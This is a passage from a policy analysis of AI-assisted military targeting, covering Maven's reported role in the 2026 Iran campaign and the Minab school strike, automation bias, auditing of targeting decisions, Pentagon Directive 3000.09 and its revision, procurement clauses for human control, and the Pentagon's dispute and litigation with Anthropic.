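- more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026);
- more than 5,500 by the second week, according to DefenseScoop;
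- more than 13,000 in 38 days, by a White House count that Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports.

In *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services*, Cooper (2026), the head of US Central Command, reported over 13,500 strikes in the same 38 days. The number of targets may be lower, because a target can be struck more than once. His statement doesn't mention AI in targeting.

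The best available figure for the number of targets proposed is "hundreds". It comes from a Washington Post passage, quoted by the link blog skybrian, in which two people familiar with the system said that Maven, with Claude, had suggested them during the planning, with coordinates and an order of priority. India TV's *How US military used AI to attack Iran and hit 1,000 targets* (2026) changed this to say that an AI system had identified and struck nearly 1,000. Some of the targets struck may have come from lists that analysts drew up years earlier, and American forces may never have struck some of those that Maven suggested. None of these accounts gives the number of targets proposed over the whole campaign or the number that people rejected.

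DefenseScoop reports that Cooper promised in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and added that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. This declared standard makes clear who decides, but it doesn't specify what that person has to know or check first.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Counts of the dead range from over 150 to over 170, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. For years, satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, an analyst noticed some of the changes as early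 as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

Officials first told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, as Klare notes. Bloomberg later reported that an internal Pentagon inquiry partly blamed heavy dependence on AI, along with faulty intelligence and old images. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials told Bloomberg that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying its deficiencies. The order for an overwhelming first assault had also left less time to finalise targets, and the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians.

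The Pentagon has not published the inquiry. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, while the retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision. Both can be true, and if Petraeus is right, the United States kept Cooper's promise at Minab. But the staff apparently assumed that the software was checking the age of the intelligence, and the company that built it did not consider that check its responsibility.

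### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output when other available evidence should raise doubts. It leads people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the computer did not warn them about it. The reported expectation that Maven would flag old intelligence fits the second kind of mistake.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that announced important events. The computer was usually right, but it failed to announce a few events. Students with the computer responded to 59 per cent of the events it missed, while students with only the gauges responded to 97 per cent of the same events. When the computer made a wrong recommendation, students often followed it even though reliable gauges contradicted it.

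In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to targeting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. The people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short training course might therefore make officers trust AI more without making them better at spotting its errors, although the study can't prove this because it compared different people.

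Neither experiment gives an error rate for trained officers who use Maven in a war. The students risked nothing, and the 9,000 were members of the public. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, who is concerned that approval could become "a mere formality". The experiments make this plausible but don't confirm it. Following a machine's advice is sensible when the machine is right more often than the person, so an auditor would have to find out whether officers notice when it is wrong.

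### What an auditor could measure

If an auditor had a targeting cell's complete log, including the proposals that people rejected, they could measure the five things listed in the table. Each measurement could make a careful cell look careless.

| Measure | What a poor result suggests | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per approval | The officer could not have read the evidence | Colleagues had studied the target for weeks, and this was the last step |
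| Rejection rate | Officers accept whatever the software proposes | The proposals are good, or an earlier stage removed the bad ones |
| Information shown | The officer had no means of noticing an error | The officer learned the rest in a briefing |
| Independent sources consulted | Nobody tested the proposal against other evidence | One source was decisive, or no other was available in time |
| Planted test cases | Officers approve targets that are known to be wrong | Nobody could have found the error from the material provided |

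An outsider without the log can still use staff numbers to estimate the time available for each target. CSIS reports that in a series of American exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. Working twelve hours a day, 20 people have 240 hours between them, or about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. The older cell would have had 24 hours of staff time for each. The real campaign in Iran probably used more than one cell and many targets prepared in advance. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour, but the exercises are good evidence only for the speed, because they didn't measure rigour.

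**Rejections.** A low rejection rate means little unless the auditor also knows how often the software is wrong. If 100 out of 1,000 proposals are wrong and officers reject only 20, at least 80 wrong targets get through, even if every rejection was correct. In general, when the software's error rate is *e* and the rejection rate is *r*, the share of proposals that are both wrong and approved is at least

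*e − r*

If the error rate were 1 per cent, the same 20 rejections could include every mistake. The auditor could estimate *e* by having specialists re-examine a random sample of proposals without telling them what the officers decided. This would take a lot of expert time, and the specialists may not know the truth about every target either.

An auditor should record what was on the officer's screen. At Minab, an officer who saw only the main database could not have learned about the playground, however long they studied the entry. Counting sources can mislead, because ten data feeds that repeat one old record amount to a single source. Denmark's military manual, which Sari cites, asks for several types of information, preferably independent of one another. An auditor could check for independence by finding out who first collected each piece of evidence and when.

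**Planted cases.** These are the best test of attention, because the auditor knows the right answer. Say the auditor adds 50 false targets to a cell's list, such as clinics that an old record describes as barracks but that recent images clearly show to be clinics. If officers approve 10 of them, the estimated failure rate is 20 per cent, with a margin from roughly 10 to 34 per cent because the sample is small. A second group could then judge the same cases without the software's recommendation. If they approve only 2, much of the difference is probably due to automation bias. (The figures are invented.)

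A planted target must never reach a weapon, so an auditor would probably have to run this test in exercises, where officers have more time and may suspect a test. A good result would therefore be weaker evidence about wartime than a bad one. But results from planted targets are harder to manipulate than the other measures. A force that knows auditors look at review time and rejections can tell its officers to leave each window open for two minutes and reject one proposal in twenty.

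Auditors might also want to know whether fewer civilians die, but none of these measures shows this directly. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia. Even a more accurate system can lead to more civilian deaths if it lets a force strike many more targets. Former American officials told O'Connor (2026), for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the software largely did what it was programmed to do, but that the people using it may be unable to keep up.

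All of this requires access to logs that the armed forces hold. Hashes of the logs deposited elsewhere could reveal later changes, as they could for other attack records. A company may see some of the evidence, as Microsoft did when it examined Israeli use of its cloud services, but a rival state would normally see only the strikes.

### The duty to verify a target

The law already requires people to check a target before they attack it. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but Sari notes that the duty is also part of customary law, which applies to states that have not signed a treaty. He divides it into four tasks:

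1. gathering information about the possible target;
2. assessing how reliable that information is;
3. deciding whether the target is one that the law allows them to attack;
4. confirming that the person or object they are about to attack is the one they have assessed.

The duty concerns the particular person or building, so it isn't enough to establish that most people with a high score are militants. If the allegations about Lavender are accurate, the software performed nearly all of the first three tasks, and the officer added a check of the target's sex. That check adds very little because, as Sari notes, being a male of military age is an insufficient basis for attack even under the American law-of-war manual.

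The reported failure at Minab was in the second task, since the record was years out of date. The duty continues after a target is put on an approved list. According to Sari, Danish and Norwegian guidance requires current intelligence and continued reassessment until the attack. He also considers judging the credibility of intelligence one of the harder parts of targeting to automate, so the staff's reported trust in Maven looks especially misplaced.

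A mistaken strike is not automatically a breach, however, because the duty is to make a feasible effort, which depends on the time, the danger and the reconnaissance available. States also disagree about how sure an attacker must be. Under Norway's manual, a target must be more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires a good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation. A force with the time and means to check a particular target must still do so, even if its system is right 90 per cent of the time and would therefore meet the Norwegian standard on average before any human review. At Minab, checking recent satellite images was probably feasible.

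Sari goes further and argues that nothing in Article 57 reserves these tasks for humans, so a machine may carry them out if it meets the standard the law sets for people. On this reading, where people could verify a target with more confidence, the duty requires their involvement, other things being equal, unless the delay would disadvantage the attacker far more than it would protect civilians. The ICRC disagrees and holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful. Both arguments are about autonomous weapons, but the duty is the same when software only proposes the target.

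In the ICRC's view, an officer who approves a target without thinking has failed to make a judgement that the law requires. On Sari's reading, a 20-second approval may be lawful if the software and the earlier stages had already verified the target properly. His reading seems closer to the text of the duty, but it depends on somebody measuring how well the software and its users perform together. If only the force has those measurements, outsiders cannot check whether the short approval was enough.

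### Outside the rules on autonomous weapons

As described, Lavender and Maven produce information, and a human makes at least one decision between that information and any use of force, so neither is an autonomous weapon system. The Geneva text does not cover a list of 37,000 people because it has no separate rule on human review of AI-proposed targets, though it does cover a munition that searches for radars on an empty coast.

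One reason to draw the line there is that armed forces use software for maps, weather, fuel and intelligence, and a weapons treaty that covered everything that informs an attack would have no clear limit. But Sari describes a loophole that some delegations saw in the negotiations. If a weapon counts as autonomous only when it identifies, selects and engages a target by itself, a person who routinely approves whatever it proposes could be enough to take it outside the rules. Sari proposes reading "select" broadly, to cover the whole process of finding and choosing a target. This might bring a weapon with a token operator under the rules, but probably not Lavender, because the software doesn't release the bomb.

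The legal review of new weapons may not apply either if a state argues that targeting software is not a weapon. That argument can be challenged, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also covers new means and methods of warfare, but each state decides for itself what to review.

States could write a separate rule for AI systems that propose targets without agreeing on what human control means. They could require, for example, that every proposal include the date and source of its evidence, and that forces log rejected proposals as well as approved ones and regularly test their officers with planted false targets. Rivals would still have reason to keep the test results secret, since a high failure rate would show an enemy how to get a false target approved.

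## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, which sets the main American rules on autonomy in weapons, also doesn't cover Maven, because Maven isn't a weapon. For the weapons it does cover, the directive is much more detailed than the Geneva text. The United States rejects an international definition of human control, so the directive is a good test of whether anyone can hold such a state to its declared standard.

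### Two rounds of approval

The Department of Defense first issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The new version is 24 pages, up from 15, and adds a flowchart and an advisory working group, but experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it set no major new limits on autonomous weapons.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and from three again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, so it includes a prototype that troops take to war but not one that they try out in an exercise. The officials have to verify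 different things at each stage:

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Training, tactics and interfaces demonstrably let them exercise it |
| Area and time | The design keeps engagements within the limits that commanders intend | No separate check, though the general testing rules cover this |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance against a realistic enemy, and engineers can correct the software quickly |
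| Later changes | No separate check | A monitoring regime covers changes in surroundings, data and use that could cause failures |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

The radar-hunting munition described earlier would need both approvals. Later modifying it to recognise a second kind of radar would require a new review only if the change took it beyond what the officials had approved. The armed service that owns the munition can ask the working group whether a review is necessary, but doesn't have to. Human Rights Watch called for more clarity about who makes that decision.

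Four kinds of weapon do not need senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons, whose operators select the targets, provided the department intends no mode of the weapon to work autonomously;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks by firing at objects such as missiles;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again by firing at objects;
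- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, as some jammers do.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on what the department intends. A munition with a hidden autonomous mode could avoid review as long as nobody planned to use that mode, whereas the Geneva text would classify the munition by its capabilities. The directive partly closes this gap by forbidding commanders to use or modify an exempt weapon outside the terms of the exemption without specific approval.

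The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or munitions that an operator steers by hand. Michael Horowitz, whose experiment on automation bias appears above, ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office in 2023. He told DefenseScoop (2023) and other reporters that several other policies already governed cyber systems.

### Tests without a pass mark

The testing rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, even those exempt from senior review. Testers have to examine the hardware and software, look for unanticipated behaviour, and try the weapon against an enemy who adapts. They must also check that software changes made after the first operational tests haven't weakened critical safety features. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the area and time its commander intended must stop or get further input from an operator.

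None of these rules includes a number, so an auditor could not tell from the directive alone whether a weapon met them. The directive requires the department to minimise failures, but defines this as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The department may have numbers elsewhere, since an under secretary oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

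In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review if one of the four reviewing officials asks. The waiver covers only the review and its criteria, so the testing rules and the design requirement for human judgement still apply. But without the review, no senior official has to confirm that the tests took place. The directive also doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver can last.

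The deputy secretary, who decides whether autonomous weapons can skip the review, also supervises their delivery and so has a further reason to want them quickly. The manager of all the military's unmanned and autonomous programmes reports directly to the deputy secretary under *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, issued by the Department of War (the Pentagon's secondary name since September 2025).

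### No human decision on each target

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to control every attack, although news reports often describe it in one of these ways. The *Defense Primer* explains that the human judgement the directive calls for means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it.

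The directive does not require a human decision on each target, although the Pentagon could easily have written that rule. Only semi-autonomous weapons need an operator to select their targets, and the directive defines selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets. The senior review exists so that officials can approve weapons that select targets themselves.

Even the central requirement is mainly about design. Weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgement, and the armed services must certify that operators have the training to do so. Another clause requires the people who authorise or operate a weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. An officer who launched the radar munition carelessly might breach that clause even though the munition met the design requirement.

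Pentagon officials sometimes promise more than this. In a June 2026 Bloomberg report, republished by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing present practice, which the Pentagon could change without amending the directive. In April it had approved a new targeting doctrine that foresees AI initiating actions while humans monitor it and allows for "completely autonomous systems" in the future. The doctrine isn't classified, but the Pentagon has not published it.

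### Who can check compliance

The Pentagon does most of the checking itself. Its operational testing office sets standards and approves test plans for the largest programmes, and its general counsel coordinates the legal reviews. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the testing office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

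The inspector general, who works inside the department, can audit any part of it, but the directive gives the office no special role. By law, the defence secretary can block an audit that requires access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence, but must then explain the decision to Congress.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress from outside the Pentagon. The GAO surveyed officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including weapons. Four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the project after deployment. Most had taken at least first steps to follow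 the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage.

GAO measured these projects against a 2021 memo and did not examine the directive's senior reviews. But the department must have a monitoring regime before it fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval. If any of the three officials who answered "don't know" was working on such a weapon, that answer would point to a gap that the reviewers should find. The survey also shows that GAO can question officials about unfinished projects and publish their answers.

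Congress has given itself three sources of information through recent defence authorisation acts:

- Under the act for 2024, the department must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons.
- Under the act for 2025, it must report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
- Under the act for 2026, it must notify the committees of each waiver within 30 days.

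Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that a waiver notice must be unclassified and give the reasons, the weapon and the expected duration, though the department can add a classified annex. The department is only required to send the notice to the committees, so it may not become public.

The public knows almost nothing about how the review process has worked. In a 2019 report cited by Human Rights Watch, the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review. In January 2023 an official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons, and in September a spokesperson gave DefenseScoop (2023) the same answer. As of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or already had them. Outsiders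 cannot tell whether the Pentagon has held any reviews or ever granted a waiver.

### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave it 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year afterwards. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

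No revised directive seems to have appeared in public by early December. The defence committees may know more, since the department would have to notify them of a change. Without a new text, the best guides to what might change are the memorandum and the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act, finished in June.

| Subject | 2023 directive | June 2026 memorandum | Senate committee draft |
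|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Weapons must be designed to allow it | Does not use the term, but commanders remain accountable | The department must ensure that personnel exercise it |
| Stopping a weapon | Clear procedures for operators to deactivate functions | Systems must be "controllable" | Supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and fail-safes for manual control |
| Records | Technology and data sources that relevant staff can audit | No specific duty | Records of the data and logic behind target selection |
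| Failures | Monitoring to show when a weapon needs more tests | General testing and evaluation | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Who can change the rule | The department | The president | Congress |

The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". It doesn't require a person to do either, so software that shuts down a faulty munition might qualify. Pakistan worried about the same ambiguity in Geneva when the word "human" was separated from "control". But the definition applies only to the memorandum, and the revised directive could keep the old requirement for human judgement word for word.

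The Senate draft would instead write the existing review process into law. Its duty to ensure that people exercise judgement is stronger than a duty to design weapons that allow it. Records of target selection would also be much more useful to an auditor than a general promise that technology is auditable. The radar munition might have difficulty meeting the draft's requirements, because nobody can supervise it once jamming cuts the link. But the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it would give more work to the testing office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut.

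It is uncertain whether these provisions will survive. In December Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about whether the same act would support a separate plan for an autonomous warfare command. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had written to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum, asking how a rapid revision would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians in countries that host American forces. Hegseth isn't required to answer such letters, though they put the questions on the public record.

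The directive's definitions may also change. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that they need only an update. CSIS discusses treating a whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That might bring Maven under the directive, depending on where the Pentagon drew the system's boundary.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the new command should be operating by October 2027, with powers like those of an armed service. The 2023 directive requires the armed services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to submit weapons for review. Its general rule on approval would still cover weapons that the new command developed, but the revision should name who has to submit them.

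### What an audit against the directive could establish

An auditor could check a good deal of the directive without deciding what human judgement means. Say an inspector general finds 40 programmes for weapons with autonomous functions. The files contain documented exemptions for 25 of them, both approvals for 12 and a waiver for one:

*40 − 25 − 12 − 1 = 2 programmes unexplained*

If troops already use those two weapons, somebody has probably broken the rules, whatever "appropriate" means. (The figures are invented.) The directive makes an under secretary responsible for guidance that requires programmes to document their exemptions, so a missing record would also be worth reporting. The auditor would then have to examine the 25 exempt weapons to see whether their exemptions were justified. People could still disagree about whether the 12 approved weapons allow enough human judgement.

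Congress can also act on this kind of audit by withholding money from a programme that skipped its review. No body in Geneva has a comparable power. A rival state gains much less from the audit, because the department sends its reports to congressional committees and keeps most of the evidence secret, so the rival has to rely on the published text, press reports and its own intelligence.

The Pentagon could narrow this gap by publishing how many weapons it approved, rejected and exempted by waiver each year. These totals would show whether the waiver had become the normal route, which matters because a weapon fielded under a valid waiver complies with the directive. They would reveal little about how any weapon works, though an enemy might infer from a sudden rise in waivers that the Pentagon was in a hurry.

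A state that declares a standard can also rewrite it. A weapon that broke the rules in August could comply in September without any change to its software. An audit therefore has to name the version of the standard it applies, as Zhao recommends for claims about civilian AI agents. Allies and rivals would notice if the Pentagon deleted the words "human judgment" from a published standard, but they wouldn't notice a change in a secret document, such as the classified annex ordered for the June memorandum.

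### Russia, China, India and Israel

None of these four states appears to have published a comparable standard for who must approve an autonomous weapon, at what stage and on what criteria. China's 2022 working paper is only a proposal for international talks. Russia has presented the Geneva group with a 2022 defence ministry concept for AI in weapons, which seems to consist mostly of general principles. India's armed forces launched a framework in 2024 for judging whether military AI is trustworthy, but it is closer to a testing guide than an approval procedure for autonomous weapons. Israel argued in Geneva that people can exercise their judgement before a weapon operates. An auditor could look for evidence of that judgement, but would need a published Israeli order to know what evidence should exist.

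This puts the United States at a slight disadvantage, because critics can accuse the Pentagon of ignoring its own review procedure but can't make an equivalent charge against the other four. If the Pentagon moves more of its rules into classified documents, the other states will have even less reason to publish theirs.

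## Procurement rules and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's directive lists what officials must verify before they approve an autonomous weapon, but much of the evidence comes from procurement. A military buying a weapon writes down its requirements, tests what it receives and signs for it. These records are useful to an auditor because they predate any use of the weapon, so nobody wrote them to excuse a strike that went wrong. During procurement, someone also has to decide whether to make "human control" a requirement that a supplier can meet or fail.

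### One purchase from start to finish

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 report by Goussac and Boulanin for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides a typical purchase into six phases. The buyer assesses the need, specifies technical requirements, invites bids, chooses a supplier, manages the contract and delivery, and reviews the result. With AI, these phases often overlap or repeat because the software keeps changing.

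Suppose a force wants to buy 2,000 of the radar-hunting munitions described earlier. The table lists what a careful buyer would keep, though many buyers keep less. It regroups the phases and adds withdrawal from service.

| Stage | What an auditor could demand | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The statement of need and the alternatives considered | Whether the force planned from the start for attacks that no operator approves |
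| Tender | The specification and the winning bid | Which operator tasks the supplier promised, and in what words |
| Testing | Raw results of the buyer's own trials, including failures | Whether trained operators could perform those tasks |
| Legal review | The review, with the software version and uses it assumed | Whether lawyers examined the weapon that troops received |
| Acceptance | The signed certificate and any waivers | Who accepted the weapon, and with which known faults |
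| Updates | A log of software versions and repeated tests | Whether the recall function still works after the latest change |
| Withdrawal | Disposal records by serial number | Whether any munitions that should be gone are still in stock |

The statement of need is easy to overlook. Goussac and Boulanin want buyers to ask whether they need AI at all and whether something simpler would do. If the force wrote in that statement that enemy radars switch on for only a few seconds, too briefly for an operator to approve each attack, it can't later claim that it always intended an officer to do so.

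AI is harder to test than an ordinary missile, which behaves much the same way each time under the same conditions. Engineers often can't explain why a machine-learning system produced a particular output, and trials cover only some of the situations it will meet. Goussac and Boulanin therefore insist that buyers keep an independent capacity to test suppliers' claims, using their own experts or outside evaluators they trust. In November 2025 Britain's Ministry of Defence launched a pilot of this kind, the AI Model Arena, which compares AI models on performance, reliability, robustness and security. These criteria don't assess the operator, so a recognition model could score very well and still be used in a munition that nobody can recall.

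Software updates also complicate the legal review. The duty to review applies to a "new" weapon, but Additional Protocol I doesn't define "new", and a munition may receive new software every month. Goussac and Boulanin suggest settling part of this in the contract, which can specify when the lawyers must review the weapon again and require the supplier to hand over the documents they need.

### What faster buying leaves out

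The SIPRI report's first finding is that states are trying to buy military AI faster, by working more closely with suppliers, fielding early versions and improving them later, and experimenting with new ways to establish that a system is safe and lawful. Under older procurement methods, the F-35 fighter took from the mid-1990s to 2011 to get from concept to first delivery, while two companies told British MPs that AI products take weeks or months.

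Goussac and Boulanin examined three countries:

- Ukraine runs an online market, Brave1, where military units choose from more than 1,000 products and buy directly. Products reportedly pass a legal and ethical review, but little is known about how it works.
- The United States set out in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, using a type of agreement that bypasses the usual purchasing regulations.
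- Britain's procurement model of 2024 limits equipment programmes to five years and digital ones to three. It doesn't explain how the ministry's promises about responsible AI apply.

The other two findings are that existing legal duties and policy promises already have practical consequences for buyers, and that the current reforms are a chance to act on them. The report recommends that states write their commitments into their purchasing procedures, publish what they expect of suppliers, and discuss procurement in international talks on military AI. Publishing these expectations would help outsiders most. Goussac and Boulanin want the published documents to include acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols, which the Pentagon's directive lacks.

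Their evidence supports the claim that procurement could carry such commitments, but they cite no purchase in which a requirement for human control changed or stopped a weapon. They also compare nine sets of principles for military AI from 2019 to 2025, and an explicit role for humans is the least common of the seven principles they count. A buyer who copied the published principles into a contract might therefore leave out human control.

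### Which standards bind anyone

Several bodies have written standards that a contract could use. Most of them bind nobody until a buyer writes them into the contract.

JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, is binding inside the ministry. Version 1.1, from November 2024, mandates "ambitious, safe and responsible practices" for all defence projects that include AI. Goussac and Boulanin report that every military command has since nominated a senior officer to put the ministry's principles into effect. An auditor would therefore at least know which officer to question in each command. Suppliers have to follow the directive only as far as their contracts require.

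NATO's principles for responsible military AI are political commitments covering lawfulness, accountability, traceability, reliability, governability and bias. The alliance revised its AI strategy in July 2024 and wants its members to share facilities for testing AI. A NATO review board began work on a certification standard in 2023, but each ally would decide whether to require certification from its suppliers.

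The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) publishes more technical voluntary standards. IEEE 7001, from 2021, grades a system's transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups, including accident investigators. IEEE 7009, from 2024, covers the design of autonomous systems that fail safely, and IEEE 3119, from 2025, covers how public bodies should buy AI. A contract that required a particular transparency grade for accident investigators would create a real duty, because the supplier could fail to meet it. None of the three standards defines how much human control a weapon needs.

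### A clause that a supplier can fail

A contract might require only that "the system shall allow appropriate human control". The supplier could fit a stop button to the prototype and claim to have complied. If the button worked badly under jamming, the buyer would have no agreed reason to reject the delivery, and an auditor five years later would have no basis for finding a breach.

A checkable clause for the radar munition would need five things:

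- **a task:** an operator who has completed the standard course orders a recall, and the munition turns away from its target;
- **test conditions:** the order comes at any moment until ten seconds before impact, while the operator supervises four munitions through ordinary radio interference;
- **a pass mark:** the recall fails on no more than one of 93 test flights;
- **audit rights:** the buyer's testers and an outside auditor may watch any test, repeat it on munitions picked at random from deliveries, and keep the raw data;
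- **notice of changes:** the supplier reports every software change 30 days in advance, with a hash of the new version, and the buyer may repeat the test before installing it.

A separate clause would have to specify what the munition does when it loses the link altogether. For software that proposes targets, the task could be to reject planted false targets, as in the tests suggested for Maven.

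The pass mark needs some care. If a munition ignores a share *p* of recall orders, its chance of failing at most once in *n* flights is

*(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹*

A munition that ignores 5 per cent of orders has about a 5 per cent chance of passing the 93-flight test, so a munition that passes probably ignores fewer than that. A rule of no failures in 59 flights gives the buyer the same assurance with fewer flights, but it is harder on a good supplier. A munition that ignores only 1 per cent of orders would fail the shorter test about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the longer one. Before they sign, the parties can argue about these numbers without defining human control.

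Rival states would see none of this unless the buyer published the clause. A published clause would be a precise declared standard, but an enemy could also learn from it that nobody can stop the munition in its last ten seconds. The buyer could publish the form of the test and keep the most sensitive figures secret.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Software companies also set conditions on how customers may use their products, and in 2026 two such conditions led to a lawsuit. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber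 operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

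The Pentagon had planned a very different standard clause in 2022. According to Goussac and Boulanin, it was to cover independent testing, performance monitoring, and what happens when a system can't be used in line with the department's ethical principles. That clause would have given the Pentagon evidence about the product, whereas "any lawful use" protects the Pentagon's freedom to use it.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which could shut it out of defence work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei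 replied publicly on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, according to WFMD, a local radio station. Hegseth formally designated the company under two laws on 3 March.

The two limits would have been little use to an auditor even if the Pentagon had accepted them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that they were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude. The government version of Claude records risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic can't read them. If an officer had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, the company would probably have learned of it from a leak.

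### Two designations, two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March, because the two laws have different routes of appeal. Section 3252 of the military code concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers the same kind of risk from "any person".

| Date in 2026 | Section 3252 (California) | Supply Chain Security Act (Washington) |
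|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the government's measures | |
| 8 April | | Appeals court refuses to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules the measures unlawful and blocks them permanently | |
| 25 September | | Appeals court upholds the designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | | Government opposes a rehearing |

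In California, the government at first argued that Anthropic could access its software after the Pentagon had installed it. It later backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining argument was that the department could no longer trust the company. Lin found that officials really wanted to make an example of a critic, which violated the First Amendment, and that they had denied Anthropic a fair hearing. She pointed out that Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security a few days before calling it a risk, and that his department kept negotiating with it afterwards.

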